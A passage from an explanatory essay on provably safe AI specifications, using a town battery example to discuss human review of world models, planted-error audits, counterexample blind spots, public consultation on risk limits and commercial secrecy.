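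The proofs about Signal's code ran to about 6.5 million lines, but people had to trust only about 26,000. At 200 lines an hour, reading 26,000 lines takes about three weeks of work, while reading 6.5 million would take about 16 years. This saving is possible only because a program can check the proofs, and it can't check whether a repair figure is true.

Ammann cites no user studies showing that people would review those remaining parts well, and Siu and colleagues' results suggest that they might not. ARIA's emphasis on edge cases and counterexamples is a sensible response. Siu and colleagues similarly recommend showing people examples of what a rule allows and having them choose between several rules. In the battery example, the engineers could look at 50 possible evenings and mark each one acceptable or unacceptable. If they disagree with the specification about an evening, either their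 judgment or the specification is wrong. Judging a particular evening is probably easier than judging a formula, but researchers still need to test this.

A program can find only the counterexamples that the model can describe, which is a serious limitation. It might produce an evening with high demand and a slow repair, but never one with a battery fire, because the model has no variable for fire. An AI system could use its general knowledge to suggest missing hazards, probably including fire. But if the same AI or a similar one wrote the model, its suggestions may miss the same hazards.

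ARIA could measure how well its tools work by planting errors in a model. Suppose reviewers find 18 of 20 planted errors, along with 9 real ones. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the model originally had about ten, so about one is left. The estimate would be too low for omissions and for errors that look reasonable, but it would be much more informative than asking reviewers how confident they are.

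### Deciding how much risk is acceptable

People can challenge a value judgement most easily when it is a single number in a known place. The limit of 10 in 10,000 is easy to find and change, and people can use the verifier to see the effect of a change. With a limit of 20 in 10,000, the AI could have sold half the stored energy instead of a quarter, which might have lowered everyone's bills.

Whether residents would accept a limit may depend on how it is described. A nightly blackout risk of 10 in 10,000 sounds tiny, but if the risk were at that limit every night, the town would have a 31% chance of at least one blackout in a year. A fair consultation would have to present both figures.

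Residents also have different things at stake. Suppose nine in ten would accept a limit of 20 in 10,000 in return for cheaper electricity, and the tenth, who depends on a ventilator at home, wants 1 in 10,000. A majority vote gives 20 and an average gives about 18, so the person who could die has little effect on the limit either way. A better agreement might use some of the income from selling electricity to buy that person a backup battery. Neither the engineers nor the company that sells the AI has any special authority to make this choice.

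Ammann wants research on how the people affected can deliberate about such limits, and on mathematical bargaining methods that work with incomplete information about what those people want. An explicit specification makes this kind of negotiation possible, but it doesn't give anyone the right to take part. Babylon's network was also explicit, but its most persistent critic could see only the chatbot's replies.

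Commercial secrecy could make the same thing happen with safety proofs. Ammann is interested in techniques that would let a company prove its system meets a specification without revealing sensitive information. A regulator could then verify the proof without seeing the model. But if the company also kept its assumptions secret, nobody outside it could ask whether "repair time" includes the drive. The company could reasonably hide its prices and customer records, but residents would still need to see the limit, the list of hazards and the source of every number the bound depends on.
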